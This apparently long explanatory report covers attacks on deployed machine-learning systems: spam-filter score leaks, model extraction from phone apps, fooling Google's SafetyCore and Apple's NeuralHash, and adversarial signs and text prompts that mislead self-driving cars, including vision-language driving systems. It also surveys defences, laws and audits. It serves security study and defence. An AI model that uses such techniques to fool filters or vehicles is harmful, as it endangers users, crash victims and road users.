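### The Proofpoint spam filter

Attackers could copy part of Proofpoint's email filter using the scores it wrote into email headers, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. Outsiders could see these scores because some mail servers returned undeliverable messages with the headers attached. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records that someone who collected the scores could train a copy of the model and use it to write emails that scored well.

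Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an intermediate result from one of several detection engines, which looked for spam but not malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. The company had an interest in downplaying the problem, and it didn't publish a test of how quickly a copy went out of date. Frequent updates alone may not be enough, since attacks on the file-type model Magika still worked 35% of the time after retraining.

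Raff and colleagues nevertheless see no need for a resistant model here, because the rest of the filter still worked. Customers could also easily close the leak by rejecting mail to non-existent addresses earlier, or by removing the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint says doesn't affect filtering. Cylance had no such option, because its product couldn't work on a customer's computer without the model.

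### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps contain models too. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun and Sun, 2020) examined 1,468 such apps and found that 41% did not protect their models. Fairly simple methods extracted models from 66% of the apps that did. In total, about 80% of the apps had models that were either unprotected or extracted despite protection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) cites a larger study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps.

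AI models in phone apps usually come in a format that produces answers but not gradients. This gives little protection. Researchers converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps into a format that provides gradients. Developers also round a model's parameters to save space, which makes gradients harder to compute, but the file includes the scale needed to recover the original parameters approximately. If the rounded values are 0.02 apart, each recovered parameter is within 0.01 of the original, which is usually close enough for an attack.

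*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) describes an attack on a model that Google supplies with Android. Google Messages uses the model to blur pictures that contain nudity and show a warning. The researchers, who work for the company Skyld AI, found the model unencrypted. They slightly altered three harmless pictures, and the app blurred them all. They say the same method can stop the app from blurring explicit pictures, though they chose not to show this for ethical reasons. They don't give a success rate.

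All Android devices share this model, so a picture made to fool it on one phone should work on others. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) describes this danger for devices in general. A developer could give different customers different versions, like those that Ding and colleagues trained, but an attacker could buy several devices and combine what they learned from each. Google could hide the model by running it on a server, but users would then have to send their private pictures to the company.

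Access to a model doesn't always let an attacker do harm. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* that phone users normally control what their own apps receive. Someone who photographs a mole for a skin-cancer app chooses the picture, so an attacker would have to interfere with the phone or with what the camera captures. Antivirus programs and message filters are easier targets because they check files and pictures from strangers.

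### Apple's NeuralHash

In 2021, Apple planned to check photos on users' devices for known child sexual abuse images before uploading the photos to iCloud. Its model for this, NeuralHash, turns a picture into a 96-bit fingerprint and is meant to give similar pictures similar fingerprints. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that a developer recovered the model from Apple's phone software. Another user then produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint.

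In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the model from a Mac and tested this on a larger scale. They used 20,580 dog photographs as a harmless stand-in for Apple's list of illegal images, then altered 10,000 unrelated pictures to match the fingerprints of those photographs. About 91% matched, although some had visible patches of colour. A false match could make an innocent person look guilty. The researchers also found that small changes could keep a listed picture from matching.

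Apple replied that the extracted model was not the final version. It had meant researchers to be able to inspect the part on the device, and kept a second algorithm secret on its servers. The second algorithm would examine the pictures only after 30 matches, and human reviewers would then check them. An attacker could therefore have prepared pictures against the model on the device, but could only have hoped that they also fooled the second algorithm. Apple never launched the system, so nobody could test how well this combination worked.

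Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, in a statement quoted by the digital-rights group EFF. It later explained that scanning could create new openings for data thieves and lead to bulk surveillance, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Apple didn't cite the extraction of the model as a reason.

*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed. If NeuralHash's 96-bit fingerprints were random, finding two pictures with the same one would take about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) attempts. Using pictures of faces, the researchers found several matches after about 2¹⁶ (65,536). Their method uses no knowledge of the design, so hiding the model's parameters would not have prevented the attack.

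### Encryption and protected hardware

An encrypted model on a phone has to be decrypted before it can run, and an attacker who controls the phone can then copy it from memory. Developers can also disguise the model's structure and parameters. Huang and colleagues report that DynaMO, a tool that does this, cut the share of parameters an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52% but used 28.1% more memory.

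Many phones and computers also have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the operating system can't read. This area is slow and has little memory, so running a whole model there can take far longer than usual. Developers have tried several ways to avoid this problem.

| Protection | How it works | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Disguises the model inside the app | About 1% slower |
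| TZ-LLM | Runs a language model in the protected area, with access to the phone's AI chip | First output delayed by 5% to 28%, later output 1% to 5% slower |
| Amulet | Runs a disguised model on an ordinary graphics processor and uses the protected area only for inputs and outputs | 2.8 to 4.8 times as long |
| Whole model in the protected area, without a graphics processor | Keeps everything inside | Roughly 20 to 40 times as long |

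The last two rows come from *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The final figure is calculated from their statement that Amulet is eight to nine times faster. The systems ran different models on different hardware, so the table is only a rough comparison. TZ-LLM's low overhead depends on letting the protected area use the AI chip, and Huang and colleagues say phones still lack widely adopted tools for building apps this way.

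Disguising a model's parameters protects them less when the model was built from a public one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, studied systems that disguise parameters in the protected area and do the heavy computation outside it. Many of these systems reorder the columns in a table of parameters and multiply each column by a secret number.

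Suppose a column in the public model is (2, 1), and fine-tuning changes it to (2.1, 0.9). The disguise multiplies this by 3 to get (6.3, 2.7) and moves the column elsewhere in the table. The column still points in almost the same direction as (2, 1), so an attacker can recognise it. Real columns have hundreds of numbers or more, so unrelated columns rarely match by chance.

Some systems add further masks, but Zhou and colleagues found that these also leave most of the directions intact. Changing the secret numbers regularly doesn't solve the problem, because each change gives the attacker another disguised version of the same model to compare. After undoing most of the disguise, the attacker trains the result on a set of answers from the device no larger than about 1% of the original training data. The copies closely matched the protected models.

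The team's own defence also mixes the columns with one another. It reduced the copies' average accuracy to about what an attacker could get from queries alone. But the team tested it only against their existing attack, so an attack designed for the new defence might produce more accurate copies.

Query attacks would still be possible even if the parameters were perfectly protected. Mao and colleagues allow their attacker unlimited queries and don't try to stop attacks that need only the model's answers. Amulet hides the confidence scores and returns only the label, but label-only attacks like Liu and colleagues' also work well. No company is counting the queries when the model runs on the attacker's own phone.

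### Military equipment

An enemy can obtain military equipment without anyone selling it. Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier that he fooled with the picture of Healy Hall. He compares this to a hypothetical case in which someone recovers a crashed spy drone and uses its model to design camouflage against similar drones. A drone that has to recognise targets without a radio link must carry its model, so losing one could expose every other drone that uses the same model.

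The owner will often know that a drone is missing, but may never notice that a file has been copied. It can then replace the model on its other drones, although the old model may still be a good surrogate for the new one. Lohn adds that an enemy may not need the drone, because they could guess what kind of model it uses or break into the manufacturer's systems.

### Published parameters

If a company uses a published model unchanged, an attacker can prepare a white-box attack on its product without interacting with the product, as Nasr and colleagues did with Gmail. If the company fine-tunes the model first, some details remain secret.

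| Detail | Public model used unchanged | Public model with private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Known | Known, except for any added layers |
| Parameters | Known | Original values known, final values secret |
| Training data | Secret unless the publisher releases it | Data for fine-tuning secret |
| List of labels | Usually known | Secret unless the product reveals it |
| Filters and other defences around the model | Can remain secret | Can remain secret |

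The secrets in the right-hand column may offer little protection, as Arakelyan and colleagues showed with an attack that uses only the public model. Huang and colleagues report a similar result on real products. They identified the public models behind 53 Android apps, used closely related models to attack them, and succeeded on 38.

An attacker first has to find out which public model a product uses. Raff and colleagues note that computer-vision developers so often start from networks trained on ImageNet that some details are easy to guess. Some licences require companies to name the model. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, products that use the model must display the words "Built with Llama".

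A company that builds on a public model should test its product against an attacker who has that model. It can make the attacker's work harder by retraining all the parameters instead of only the added layers. If it needs protection that doesn't depend on keeping secret which model it used, it can use adversarial training.

### Laws on training data

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template requires the provider to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer domains.

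Providers give the amount of data only in broad ranges and don't have to list individual works. The Act's preamble says the summary should be comprehensive without going into technical detail, partly to protect trade secrets.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems, which produce content such as text or pictures. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and the types of labels. They must also disclose whether any of the data is copyrighted or personal, and whether they bought or licensed any of it.

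AB 2013 has no general exception for trade secrets. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU summary requires a developer to publish a model's parameters or the training data itself.

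These summaries probably do little to help someone make adversarial examples. Even the actual training data was worth only two points of accuracy in the RAND test, and the data and labels together were worth 4 to 14 points in the tests by Jalwana and colleagues. A summary reveals less than the data itself, unless it names public datasets that the attacker can download.

Those tests used image classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to the much larger models the laws cover. But Jia and colleagues fooled closed commercial models without knowing what data the companies had used, so a list of websites would be of limited use to an attacker who can do the same. The list could be more useful for poisoning, because it shows where to plant material that the developer may collect for its next model.

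Another part of the EU template could help an attacker more, because it requires a provider that has modified an existing general-purpose model to name the original. Arakelyan and colleagues' attack relies on knowing the original model. The requirement will affect few companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally counts as the modified model's provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

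Many of the models most exposed to attack, such as ordinary spam filters and malware detectors, fall outside both laws because they are neither general-purpose nor generative. AB 2013 also exempts generative systems whose only purpose is security, those used to operate aircraft, and military systems available only to the federal government.

### Access for regulators and auditors

A developer can reveal more to an inspector than to the public. The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation on the architecture, the number of parameters and the training process, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

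Giving inspectors this access carries some risk, because they become insiders. As an illustration, if each insider had a 0.1% chance of leaking the model each year, adding five inspectors to a group of 20 people would raise the yearly risk from about 2% to 2.5%. The owner can reduce that risk by having inspectors work on the owner's servers, where they can run white-box attacks without taking away a copy of the parameters.

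The results can be public even if the model is not. Hall and colleagues want developers to publish a threat model, which states which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and what it doesn't protect against. An auditor with full access could add the model's measured accuracy under a white-box attack. Customers would then know how much protection would remain if the parameters leaked, but attackers would still not have the gradient.

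## Why can a self-driving car not hide its behaviour?

A carmaker can encrypt the model that reads road signs, but it can't stop a customer from driving past a sign and seeing what the car does. Anyone can buy, rent or ride in a self-driving car and test it without a rate limit, and its braking and steering show roughly what it has recognised. An owner can also take out the computer and examine it. The car's inputs come from public roads, where other people can put up signs or alter them. One flaw may affect a whole fleet, because a manufacturer installs the same model in many cars.

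The ways a self-driving car is exposed depend partly on who owns it. In most privately owned cars, the software assists a driver who remains responsible. A robotaxi has no driver, and the company that owns it runs it within a limited area.

| Exposure | Privately owned car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests | Yes, by anyone who buys, rents or borrows one | Limited, because the operator knows who booked each ride |
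| Access to the computer | Yes, including from damaged cars | Only through theft or an insider |
| Visible behaviour | Yes, including what the dashboard shows | Yes, to passengers and bystanders |
| Inputs that others can alter | Yes | Yes, anywhere in the service area |
| One flaw in many cars | Yes, though hardware and software vary with age | Yes, but the operator can withdraw the whole fleet |

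A robotaxi operator therefore has a better chance of keeping its parameters secret, but not of hiding how its cars behave. Waymo's robotaxis gave more than 150,000 rides a week, according to UC Irvine (2025), so someone on a busy corner could watch many cars react to the same sign.

### Testing a car from outside

Outsiders already test cars in detail. In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) measured how two commercial cars braked for a stationary car. The emergency braking systems reacted late, when a collision was close, while adaptive cruise control slowed the cars more gradually and in a wider range of conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes track tests of a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ, meant to show that third parties can assess such vehicles. An attacker could use the same kind of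 test to learn when a car starts to brake, although neither project attacked the cars.

*Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) argues that many published attacks on self-driving cars assume too much. Manufacturers keep the architecture and training data secret, and an attacker has to buy a car to query its image-recognition model. Even then, each test on the road is slow. If one pass takes two minutes, the 20 queries that fooled online image services would take 40 minutes, and the 5,000 allowed in the targeted attacks on small pictures would take nearly a week of non-stop driving.

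A car also returns less information than most online services. The dashboard either shows a sign or doesn't, with no confidence score. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three models that read speed limits. All three displayed the limit only when the car was halfway past the sign.

### Opening the computer

Insiders have taken files from several car companies, but an owner can look for the model in the car itself. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), a talk at the annual congress of a German hackers' association, describes how researchers gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer by briefly disturbing its power supply. This let them extract code, user data and a key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

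In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues did the same with Hardware 4, the computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. Tesla encrypts the model's parameters and decrypts them only in protected memory. The team found that an attacker can extract the key that protects the parameters, although the chip's most basic keys seem to be safe. The attack was mostly the same as on the previous generation, and Tesla had added no new protection against it. On the one chip they measured, the attack succeeded about every six seconds once the equipment was running.

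The team says outsiders can now search for adversarial weaknesses, but doesn't report making an adversarial example from extracted parameters. It also warns that the opportunity for outside analysis is closing. Wang and colleagues say there is no effective way to reverse-engineer commercial sign-recognition systems in general. Both can be right, since a method that works on Tesla's computer may not work on Toyota's. But if all cars with the same type of computer use the same parameters, one team's success could be enough for all of them.

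Secrecy can also work against crash victims. In a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla claimed it could not find data about the collision. According to FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), which quotes the Washington Post, the plaintiffs' lawyers gave a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents to a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. He found the key data within minutes.

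### Altered signs and real cars

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports one of the early tests on commercial cars. The security company's researchers designed stickers to fool their own image classifier, then put them on a 35 mph sign and showed it to two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras. The cars misread the sign almost immediately. The researchers then used fewer and fewer stickers, checking the display each time, until one small piece of tape made the camera read 85 mph.

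The team's own classifier, used as a surrogate, had needed four stickers. The car was easier to fool, which the team could learn only by testing it. In a further test, the cruise control began to accelerate the car towards 85 mph before the driver braked. The acceleration seemed possible only with the first version of the feature, and only when the driver switched it on in a particular way.

Mobileye's cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles at the time, though McAfee had found the flaw in just one older version. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye planned to fix that version. The tape didn't fool a 2020 car with the newest Mobileye camera, but McAfee describes that test as very limited.

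Wang and colleagues presented a much broader test at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States, and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them. They rebuilt three published attacks, made each one on two different surrogates, and ran every combination three times. Two of the 30 combinations worked all three times, both on the same car's stop-sign function, and the other 28 never worked.

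The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because the team counted the sales of five brands to keep the cars anonymous, although it tested only four. It also assumed that every car a brand sells has the same system as the one model tested.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make cars display signs that weren't there. They used an image generator to produce pictures that look like graffiti or a logo to most people but that a sign-recognition model classifies as a particular sign. Two commercial cars drove past the pictures ten times in each scenario and displayed the false sign on 97% of passes.

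| Test | Vehicles | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | Two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera | Make a 35 mph sign read as 85 | Worked repeatedly |
| Wang and colleagues | Four models from 2023 and 2024 | Hide a stop sign or speed limit | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| Ma and colleagues | Two commercial models | Make the car report a false sign | Worked on 97% of passes |

The 97% measures what appeared on the dashboard, where a driver can ignore a strange speed limit. To test what a car might do without an attentive driver, the team ran a simulation with a false stop sign. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs. Earlier attacks of the same type never stopped it, because the model recognised their pictures only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision.

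### Why attacks on commercial cars often fail

In the original papers, the three attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt fooled unfamiliar research models 51.6% of the time on average. On the commercial cars, the average was 6.67%. The drop suggests that secrecy protects these cars to some extent, because the attackers had to work from surrogate models without knowing how closely these models resembled the real systems.

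The published success rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, even though its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle. One of the two successes came from the attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%. An attacker who can try several methods on a rented car doesn't have to rely on these rates.

Part of the explanation may be that cars keep signs in memory. The team showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory until they had passed the spot, however long that took. The researchers discovered this design feature from the cars' behaviour, without opening any of them.

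This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has five separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack has a 50% chance of success each time. The attack has to succeed all five times to hide a real sign, a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. It has to succeed only once to plant a false sign, a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Wang and colleagues calculate that the gap can be this large. When they allowed for memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

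However, memory doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks. The one car from which the team managed to hide stop signs did remember them, and the only car without this kind of memory resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' recognition models probably mattered more in those cases.

The tests could also have missed a real danger. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time, so three failures are weak evidence about any single combination. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, for safety. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. A faster car has fewer chances to recognise the sign, so hiding it may be easier in ordinary traffic.

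Even when an attack fools the recognition model, the rest of the car's system may compensate, because it tracks objects over time and plans the route using other information. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks made a model miss objects more than 70% of the time without affecting how the complete system drove. The Drive's *Research shows how self-driving AI can be hijacked* notes that a car that misses a stop sign can still sense cross traffic and brake.

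The same 2026 paper describes earlier work in which patterns on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer a car out of its lane before the driver could react. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) says it is unclear whether errors found on stored data lead to failures on the road, so it tests disturbed camera and lidar data on a full-size vehicle while it drives.

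### RAND's drone test

The gap between computer tests and the real world was even wider when Zhang and colleagues tried to hide a Jeep from a drone. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of three detection models. Digitally adding patterned patches to pictures cut the models' detection rates to nearly zero. The team then printed the patches, attached them to the Jeep and filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the pattern.

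The models weren't ideal for the test. Two of them had not been trained on desert scenes, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. The team still concluded that an attacker trying to hide something from a high-flying aircraft might need a patch the size of a football field.

Distance protects a car much less than it protects a drone, because a drone can stay far away while a car has to drive up to the sign. The false signs that Ma and colleagues made worked consistently from as far as 30 metres. Distance is more of a problem for an attacker who wants to hide a sign. If a car with a memory can recognise the sign from 50 metres and the patch works only within 30, the car will have stored the sign before the patch takes effect.

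Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a nearly perfect attack can't hide a moving vehicle for long. If a patch hides the vehicle in 99% of video frames, the model still detects it in one frame in 100 on average. At 30 frames a second, that is once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough for software to track the vehicle.

A car may have less than 3.3 seconds to detect an object. If an attack succeeds on a share s of frames, independently in each frame, the model misses the object in all of n frames with probability sⁿ. At 30 frames per second, an attack that succeeds on 99% of frames hides the object for two seconds with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

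| Attack's success per frame | Average wait for a detection | Missed for 1 second | Missed for 2 seconds | Missed for 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 seconds | 4% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 3.3 seconds | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 33 seconds | 97% | 94% | 86% |

A car facing an attack that succeeds 99% of the time has a 55% chance of detecting nothing for two seconds, during which it travels about 28 metres at 50 km/h. RAND's argument works for a drone that can keep watching, but not for a car approaching a junction.

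The frames aren't independent either, though the study's figure assumes they are, as one of its notes makes clear. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same picture, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. If all the frames within each half-second gave the same result, the car would have only four independent chances to detect the object in two seconds, and it would miss all four 96% of the time.

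Changes in distance can help the car, though. An attack might work on every frame at close range but on none from further away, so an average success rate can't show whether the car will recognise the sign in time. The calculation also assumes that a single detection is enough, but some systems may need several before they act.

### Newer attacks

Recent attacks on driving models target more than sign recognition. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes patterns that steer a vehicle instead of just confusing it. A physical test vehicle told to go straight turned left or right depending on the pattern shown on a phone screen. It followed the attacker's complete sequence in every run, in two environments. The test used a research platform, not a commercial car.

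Other attacks are hard for people to see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports tests with an infrared display in front of real traffic signs. Cameras can pick up infrared light that people can't see. On a 30 km/h sign, the display fooled research models in most tests at distances of 5 to 20 metres. With the display off, the models read the sign correctly every time. Those tests didn't involve cars, and a camera that filters out infrared light might not be affected.

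Some experimental driving systems can read words because they use a vision-language model. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) found that such systems could follow misleading instructions placed on signs. The Decoder reports that the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against the driving system, which ignored pedestrians and made dangerous manoeuvres. The Drive describes a simulation in which a sign reading "Proceed" directed the model through a crossing with people on it. Burbano and colleagues also tested the attack on a real robotic vehicle, but not on a production car.

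Secrecy is of limited use against this attack. A developer can hide the model's parameters, but an attacker can still guess that the model reads text, because it has to in order to do its job. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* notes that the attacker doesn't need to hack any software. The exact wording and colours still matter, so an attacker who can test a car repeatedly has an advantage.

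### More than one sensor

A car can protect itself better if it doesn't depend on one camera. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed patch won't fool radar, so an attacker would have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once. How much this helps depends on how the car combines their reports. Suppose it has a camera, a radar and a lidar:

| When the car brakes for an obstacle | Sensors an attacker must fool to hide one | Sensors an attacker must fool to fake one |
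|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports it | 3 | 1 |
| At least two report it | 2 | 2 |
| All three report it | 1 | 3 |

No braking rule is best against both attacks that hide real obstacles and attacks that fake them. If a car brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, hiding a real one from it is hard, but an attacker can easily stop it with a fake one. Lidar can be fooled too. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that mirrors made a lidar system detect obstacles that weren't there, and the vehicle's planning software triggered an emergency stop. In traffic, the car behind might then hit it.

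Several sensors can also fail together without an attack. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang and colleagues use the official investigation to show why a majority vote among the sensors might not have saved her. Two of the three sensor types failed to identify her correctly, and the camera didn't detect her until two seconds before the impact.

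The software made this worse. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, it reclassified her at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to the investigators, the new version would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep one continuous record of the objects around it and match every sensor's reports to that record.

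Adding sensors does little to help a car read signs, because radar can't tell a 35 sign from an 85 sign. The car needs something else to compare the camera's reading with.

### Maps and memory

A stored map could provide that comparison. If the map gives a limit of 35 mph and the camera reads 85, the car can keep to the lower figure or ask the driver. This should suit robotaxis, since they work in a limited area that the operator can survey often. But none of these vehicle studies measured how many attacks a map would stop. Maps also go out of date, and a car that always trusted its map would ignore temporary signs at roadworks. If the car sometimes trusts signs over its map, an attacker could choose a believable change, such as a false limit of 25 mph on a 35 mph road.

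Memory gives a car a second way to check for consistency. Wang and colleagues showed that it protects well against attacks that hide a real sign but badly against attacks that create a false one, because the car stores the false sign too. A system could require a new sign to look the same from several distances before storing it. That would stop pictures that work only at close range, but perhaps not those of Ma and colleagues, which worked over a wide range of distances. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related check for aerial pictures, in which models run at several image sizes and their answers are compared, since a patch is unlikely to work at every size.

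### Models that resist altered signs

A resistant model can protect a car even if the attacker knows everything about the model. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) worked on PatchCleanser, a method that can guarantee the right answer for some pictures. The guarantee covers any single square patch up to a set size, which in this paper is 2.4% of the picture.

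The method covers part of the picture with a blank square, or mask, and has the model classify the result. It uses 36 mask positions, chosen so that at least one mask completely hides a patch of a given size, wherever the patch is. If the model classifies a clean picture correctly under every mask and every pair of masks (666 combinations), no patch of that size can change the final answer.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, this guarantee applied to only 4.8% of traffic sign pictures. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, and then 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Saxena and colleagues raised the share to 60.0% by training the model on masked pictures, so that it learned to use whatever remained visible.

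| ResNet-50 on traffic signs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a patch | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 99.2% | 76.6% | None |
| Ordinary training, PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| Training on masked pictures, PatchCleanser | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The method lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points compared with an ordinary model. It also needs between 36 and 666 answers from the model for each picture, so at 30 frames a second the car would have to run the model between 1,080 and about 20,000 times a second for every sign in view. A car could check fewer frames, but it would have fewer chances to read the sign. The tests were digital, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger patches or a false sign on a billboard.

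*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a test with printed patches on a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary models together read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and more resistant versions did so in 12. With so few cases, part of that improvement could be luck. The patches were made using other models, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone extracted the parameters from the car.

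Filters that look for suspicious patterns need fewer resources, but they can do more harm than the attack. Ma and colleagues tested three such filters against their own false signs. NutNet was the best at stopping the attack, cutting its success rate to 44%, but the model then detected only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved the most genuine detections, 97%, but let 83% of attacks through.

Industry may be slow to adopt these defences. In a survey described in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about a quarter of the follow-up responses raised concerns about attacks, and 84% of the people who raised them were academics. Many practitioners said that adversarial training requires extra computation and can add delays that are too long for a moving car. Adversarial training doesn't itself slow down the finished model, but a larger model or repeated checks like those of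 PatchCleanser would.

### Updates

Carmakers can also retrain a model once they know about an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested retraining with radar pictures of military vehicles. They simulated small metal reflectors on the vehicles, which lowered a standard detection score from 57% to 32%. After they retrained the model on pictures with reflectors, it scored 56%. They tested only one known attack, and didn't test whether attackers could respond with another.

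An update helps only the cars that receive it. Mobileye told McAfee that its newer cameras handled the altered signs, but that didn't help owners of the older ones. Kühnapfel and colleagues list five generations of Tesla's driving hardware between 2014 and 2023. Each may need its own version of a fix, and many cars stay in use long after their hardware goes out of production. Updates are easier for a robotaxi operator, which controls all its vehicles and can take them off the road until the update is ready.

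### Laws and recorded attacks

Laws against tampering with road signs can deter some attackers, since anyone who alters a sign risks being seen. But Ma and colleagues point out that their pictures don't have to be put on a real sign. Someone could print one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, where it would look like an ordinary design and might not break any traffic rule. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% took the pictures for real signs, though fewer than half thought they looked like something from daily life.

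A law against deliberately endangering traffic could cover such pictures, whatever they are printed on. Prosecutors would then have to know that an attack had taken place and prove that whoever put up the picture meant to fool cars.

None of these vehicle studies reports a malicious adversarial attack on a car in ordinary traffic. In 2020, McAfee described its own work as "highly academic at this time". The documented failures are accidents, such as the 16 collisions between Teslas and emergency vehicles that *PaniCar* (2025) cites. *PaniCar* examines how flashing emergency lights can keep driver-assistance systems from detecting a vehicle, and warns that an attacker could exploit the same weakness.

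As with leaked models, the lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence of safety. The attacker's picture might be gone before anyone looks for it, leaving the car's recordings as the only evidence. As the CCC talk points out, the protections that keep competitors away from Tesla's models also make it harder for outsiders to get those recordings after a crash.
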